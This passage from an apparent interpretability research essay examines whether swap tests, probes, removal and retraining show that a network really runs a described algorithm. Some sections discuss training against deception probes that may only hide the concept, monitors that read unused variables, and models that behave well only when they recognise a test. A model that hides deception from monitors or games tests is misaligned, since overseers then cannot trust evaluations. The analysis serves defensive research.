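The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search, the method for finding swappable directions, to look for one that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the swap reversed the preference on average. In the MLP, the disconnected part is the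 part that has no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual stream, it is the part that the main name-moving heads don't read.

| What the swap replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on activations that could not influence the output, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, as expected if the model uses the direction there.

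In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They show that the same test would also label h₃ in the small network an illusion, even though everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. The output weights cancel part of the h₃ direction, and without that part, a swap from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The difference between inputs will usually extend into directions that later layers ignore, so a result that relies on such a direction isn't necessarily spurious.

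Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They would interpret the MLP result as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had reported a second illusion, involving recalled facts. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was fitted to a single pair of facts and never tested on others.

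The criticism of the test is convincing, and requiring high swap accuracy would have prevented the mistake in the name task. But even high accuracy doesn't prove that the network runs the algorithm. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for a variable that no competent language model should use, one that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman. English has no such rule, and all their sentences had singular subjects. They still found a linear map for a one-billion-parameter model under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number, even on held-out sentences.

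The model's activations contain one direction that separates men from women and another that controls the verb. The map connects these directions, although the model does not. The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can make such a connection whenever the groups are far enough apart and tightly clustered. They prove the same for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations alone worked less well, but adding a linear change in just two dimensions after the rotation was enough.

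Nobody would believe the gender example, so it is harmless. Their other example is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which a published benchmark treats as a plausible variable. Using the same kind of map, they found a site in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model where swapping the carry changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions at that site, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The site evidently wasn't necessary for these sums. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the match, because language models sometimes compensate when a part they normally use is missing.

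Testing on new inputs therefore catches maps that memorise their training examples, but it can miss parasites, because both of a parasite's directions may be fully general.

### How many descriptions fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined the remaining premise, that no incompatible algorithm fits equally well. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. This network is so small that researchers can list its possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

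Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1, then excludes the case where both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms give the same outputs but use different intermediate variables.

The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- They listed every circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. There were 85. On average, each allowed 535.8 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
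- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose values they could swap with the predicted effect every time. They found 159 such mappings, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons, but this effect faded after four gates.

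These counts exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, because they treat the same algorithm at different neurons as separate explanations. A circuit that works on its own may also differ from what the complete network uses. But the two algorithms both passed every swap, so passing does not identify a unique algorithm, and choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed network and algorithm can have more than one valid map between them.

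The networks were tiny, and exhaustive counts are impossible for a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

### Does the answer have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different quantities but make the same predictions.

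This is reasonable for the three-input XOR task if only the outputs matter. All three networks are correct on every possible input, so their ordinary answers never differ. On the bracket task, the designer needs to know whether the network will apply Nested or Equal-Count to inputs where the two give different answers. The designer doesn't need to know which neurons hold the tally or which of several equivalent versions of Nested the network uses.

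Requiring correct predictions on new inputs is therefore more practical than requiring a unique description. Some evidence suggests that internal variables help make these predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, one kind of variation changed the currency in a question about whether a price falls within a range.

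Where the network computes its answer still matters to anyone who wants to monitor or change it. A monitor that reads s in the bypass network would report a value the network doesn't use to produce its answer, and a developer who corrected s wouldn't change that answer. Further training could also affect the two networks differently, because the same change to the weights that compute s would alter the intended network's answers but not the bypass network's. A designer who wants an honest language model faces both problems, and can't check every possible input as one can with three binary variables.

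## How can one tell a changed computation from a changed measurement?

Suppose a designer adds a swap loss for the record of dropped tallies, and the trained bracket network scores 100% on it. The network may now apply Nested, or it may still apply Equal-Count and respond to the swaps by some other means, as the bypass network with a second copy did. The score is the same either way, so the designer needs held-out checks, which had no influence on training. Each check can mislead, but for different reasons, so several together are much more informative than one.

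### Behaviour on diverging inputs

The most direct check is to run the network on diverging inputs.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies this check to small transformers that count letters. In one version, nearly all the original counting examples asked for the letter *a*, and only one in 1,000 asked for *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could get these right either by counting *b* or by counting *a* as before and adding one. It did well on new strings with the same relation but badly on strings without it, so it had not properly learned to count *b*.

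Failing on inputs where the candidate computations give different outputs is close to conclusive evidence that a network isn't using the described computation, but passing excludes only the alternatives the designer thought of, and only on inputs like those tested. For example, the one-layer bracket networks that used only the first symbol would correctly reject "))((", so a test made up of such strings couldn't distinguish them from Nested networks. The test also needs strings like "())(()", which begins with an opening bracket but has an unmatched closing bracket at the third symbol.

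### Probes trained afterwards

After training on a probe, researchers can label new examples and train a fresh probe on the finished model's activations. Suppose the training penalised signs of deception, and the original probe no longer detects any. If a fresh probe still separates lies from honest answers, the model's representation has changed so that the old probe can't detect it. If the fresh probe finds nothing, the model may no longer represent the concept, or may represent it in a form that this kind of probe can't read. In the toxicity experiment with a probe loss, fresh probes recovered the accuracy the original had lost, but Nanda treats the general question as open in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*.

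The accuracy of a newly trained probe is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jain and colleagues trained language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They probed the fine-tuned models for twists and, for comparison, probed one model that had learned to write twists and another that had never seen any. At the lower of two learning rates, none of their fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of the information about twists.

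However, a model may need a concept for something other than the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that never writes plot twists may still have to understand one in a story it reads. So a probe that still detects the concept doesn't prove that the behaviour is merely hidden.

### Swaps left out of training

A designer who trains with a swap loss can hold out some swaps for testing. For the bracket network, training swaps could use source strings whose tally first drops below zero near the end, and test swaps could use strings whose tally drops below zero at the start. A network that had learned to record only late drops would fail the test. Holding out swaps of the final tally would be much less useful, because Nested and Equal-Count both depend on the final tally, so a network using either could pass.

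The swap test on Senthil Kumar's condensed GPT-2 circuit is a published example of a test that the training loss did not include. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases. Two controls make this result more convincing. The success rate was 3% with a random set of connections of the same size and zero with a deliberately wrong hypothesis about the variable.

A swap can create combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces, which weakens this check. The bypass network with a second copy would therefore pass the check on the held-back swaps too.

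### Removal and self-repair

If a bracket network rejects diverging strings because of its record of drops, removing that record should make it accept them. Researchers usually remove the record by replacing the relevant activations with their average or with values from unrelated inputs. They also remove random parts of the same size for comparison, since any damage might change the answer.

A null result is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at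 least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

In the researchers' examples, disabling one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. Suppose a layer contributes 4 points to a score of 10. If disabling it makes a later layer add 2 extra points and the MLPs subtract 1 point less, the score falls only to 9, and the disabled layer appears to be worth 1 point instead of 4.

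This *self-repair* is usually partial. The researchers had trained this model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to compensate, so dropout didn't cause the self-repair.

Removing several parts at once can expose some of the compensation. In Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits, only a small share of the connections (a median of 2.5% to 15%, depending on the behaviour) lowered accuracy by five percentage points or more when closed individually. Closing the whole circuit did far more damage. When Senthil Kumar closed connections in pairs, every circuit tested had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

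The measured effect of removing a mechanism also depends on the inputs. Li and colleagues made every attention head in their bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on diverging strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). They suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A designer who tested removal only on familiar strings could wrongly conclude that the mechanism didn't matter.

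### A different family of tools

Agreement between tools that work in different ways is better evidence than repeated success with one. Jain and colleagues used probes, attention maps, pruning and retraining because each has known weaknesses.

Pruning (deleting parts of a network) gave the clearest result. In the models fine-tuned to count *b*, the researchers looked for neurons whose deletion would restore the ability to count *a*. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it and damaged the ability to count *b*. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the activations. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had added a small *wrapper*, which adjusted the output of the old computation without replacing that computation.

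Two tools can still share an assumption. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 less toxic. They used a probe to find neurons that promote toxic words and found that training made these neurons less active but barely changed their weights. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including the same version of GPT-2, and found this account incomplete because it assumes that toxicity is confined to a few neurons. Any tool limited to those neurons would have missed the rest of the change.

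### Further training

If training has only covered up an old computation, a little more training may bring it back. Researchers therefore measure how quickly the old behaviour returns and compare this with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it.

Jain and colleagues retrained their fine-tuned models to count *a* again. This took about 3,000 steps for the version that had rarely seen *b* in its original training, and 100 to 1,000 steps for versions that had seen more of *b*. A control model that had originally learned to count *b* instead of *a* needed 4,500 steps, and it learned to count *a* only at the higher learning rate.

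Twists also came back faster than a control model learned them. Before retraining, two of the six fine-tuned story models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a model that had never seen twists. After 300 steps, they wrote twists in 69% and 81% of their stories, compared with 44% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests each is based on about 16 stories, so the exact differences are unreliable.

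A small edit can sometimes reverse a trained change in behavior without retraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, preference training lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers then took seven of the neurons that promote toxic words and multiplied their input weights by ten, which made them respond to a wider range of activations. The score rose to 0.458, which shows that the old neurons still worked. The result is weaker evidence that the model had recovered its original computation, because making these neurons much more sensitive could have produced toxic text in a new way.

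### Why a fast return is hard to interpret

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that old representations can long outlast the behaviour they support. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which several expressions could stand for the same hidden symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expressions. The models soon stopped writing the other half, but when reading, they continued to treat the missing expressions as equivalent to the remaining ones for far longer.

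The researchers explain the difference by how the weights move. Training on the data consistently moves them in a direction that suppresses the behaviour, while the representations decay as random changes accumulate. If an update has size η, then t updates move a weight by about ηt if they all go in the same direction, but only by about η√t if their directions are random. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour and quadruples the number needed to lose the representations. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this pattern. A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their original values could preserve the representations throughout.

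When a model trained on English and French was then trained only on English, its French output collapsed well before step 100. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it before the representations decayed, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. The same happened with English and Turkish. In larger models that write code, the researchers saw a similar gap between the loss of output and the decay of representations only in limited cases.

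A fast return is therefore normal after brief, gentle fine-tuning, and a slow return may only mean that training lasted long enough for unused representations to decay. The speed of the return does not show which computation the model was using before the retraining.

Old abilities can return during training that doesn't teach them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes settings in which fine-tuning on new facts first hides old facts and later restores them, without practice on the old ones. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), mathematical ability that seemed lost came back after training on format alone. Researchers therefore also need a control that receives the same amount of unrelated training.

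This test has a further problem on the bracket task. Even a network that has learned Nested perfectly would probably return to Equal-Count quickly, because it only has to stop using the record of drops.

### Tools that stay correct under training

Held-out checks would matter less if the tool used in training stayed reliable. Hubinger calls this property *robust-to-training transparency* in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Suppose an interpretability tool correctly shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers then train the model until the tool shows that it doesn't. If the tool is robust to training, the model has really stopped caring about gold coins.

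Hubinger distinguishes *best-case* transparency, which concerns a part of the model that researchers choose to examine, such as one attention head, from the harder *worst-case* transparency, which concerns the whole model, such as whether any part of it is dangerous. Safety mostly requires worst-case transparency, but when Hubinger wrote, researchers had made essentially no progress on making even best-case tools robust to training. He expected that they would first have to understand the changes gradient descent makes as they happen, so that they could tell whether a given change had improved the model or exploited a flaw in the tool.

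Hubinger suggested, as an early goal, adding an interpretability measurement to training to definitively remove something that models otherwise always develop. The class selectivity experiments came fairly close, since suppressing selectivity in single neurons also reduced it in combinations of neurons.

### Calibrating the tests

Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong by applying it to networks whose algorithm they already know. Jain and colleagues used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts *a*s. Its attention is easy to read because every position attends only to the *a*s. When they fine-tuned it at a low learning rate to count *b*s, it still attended to the *a*s. The pattern changed only when they used a higher learning rate and training data in which the number of *a*s didn't predict the number of *b*s.

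A fuller calibration would include many networks that follow the description and many that only reproduce its signature, like the bypass networks. It should also include networks trained on the measurement itself. The InterpBench networks would be a useful starting point. Researchers would run the tests without knowing which network was which. They could then use the pass rates in Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a network that passes follows the description.

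### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and its predictions are untested. It would train four groups of three-layer networks on the bracket task, using the same starting weights and data orders in each group:

- **Outputs alone.** The networks train on the original strings with the ordinary loss.
- **Described target.** The loss also includes swaps of the final tally and the record of drops.
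- **Placebo target.** The second variable is now whether the string begins with an opening bracket. The causal model accepts a string if its final tally is zero and it begins with an opening bracket.
- **Diverging examples.** There is no swap loss, but 1% of the training strings are diverging strings labelled as invalid.

Like the real target, the placebo adds a variable that is unnecessary for classifying the training strings, because every valid string begins with an opening bracket. The designer should match the two swap losses on average gradient size and on the share of swaps that change the answer. The match would still be imperfect, because the first symbol is easier to compute than the record of drops.

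The main measurement is the share of diverging strings that each network rejects, counting only strings that begin with an opening bracket and don't appear in training. Nested rejects all of these strings, while Equal-Count and the placebo's causal model accept them. The researchers would also test swaps left out of training, and remove the activations that should hold the record.

| Hypothesis | Rejected after the described target | Rejected after the placebo | Held-out swaps | Effect of removing the record |
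| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network follows the description | Nearly all | As with outputs alone | Succeed | It accepts many more diverging strings |
| Only the swap score improved | As with outputs alone | As with outputs alone | May succeed | Little change |
| Any added loss favours Nested | More than with outputs alone | Also more, by a similar amount | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
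| The network applies Nested by another route | Nearly all | As with outputs alone | May succeed | Little change |

Behaviour on strings where the rules diverge would show whether the target changed the rule, and the placebo would show whether the target's content was responsible. Only the removal test clearly separates a network that follows the description from one that applies Nested in another way, but self-repair could make the two look the same. The researchers should therefore also remove any other parts from which a fresh probe can read the record.

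The group trained on diverging examples would show how reliably these networks can learn Nested when the data require it. It would also be the right comparison for further training, because it would show how quickly a network that has learned Nested returns to Equal-Count.

The experiment would need many networks because training on the original data sometimes produces Nested. In Wang and Murfet's runs, mean accuracy on diverging inputs was 0.310. Suppose, as a simplification, that 31% of networks trained on outputs alone follow Nested and that the described target raises this to 50%, an increase of 19 percentage points. With 100 independent networks per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the increase would be clear, but with 30 per group the margin would be about 24 points, larger than the increase.

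### How much a run of passes can show

Even if a network rejects every diverging string in a test, it may accept some others. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials.

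The bound assumes the trials are independent and representative of the inputs that matter. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less information than 300 different questions. If the bracket strings in the test are all short, the bound doesn't apply to long ones.

A language model that recognises tests can break the second assumption. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of them at random. Only the remaining trials can reveal a failure, so the bound on its failure rate outside tests becomes

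p ≲ 3 / [n(1 − r)].

If the model recognises 90% of 300 tests as tests, only about 30 are informative, and even if it passes all of them, its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 10%. If it recognises all 300, passing them is compatible with any failure rate in ordinary use.

Developers usually don't know r, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that they can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. They could use real conversations instead, but it is often hard to tell whether an answer in one was honest. A probe for test recognition could help them estimate r, unless they had already used that probe as a training target, as in Nanda's example of a model that refuses for the wrong reason.
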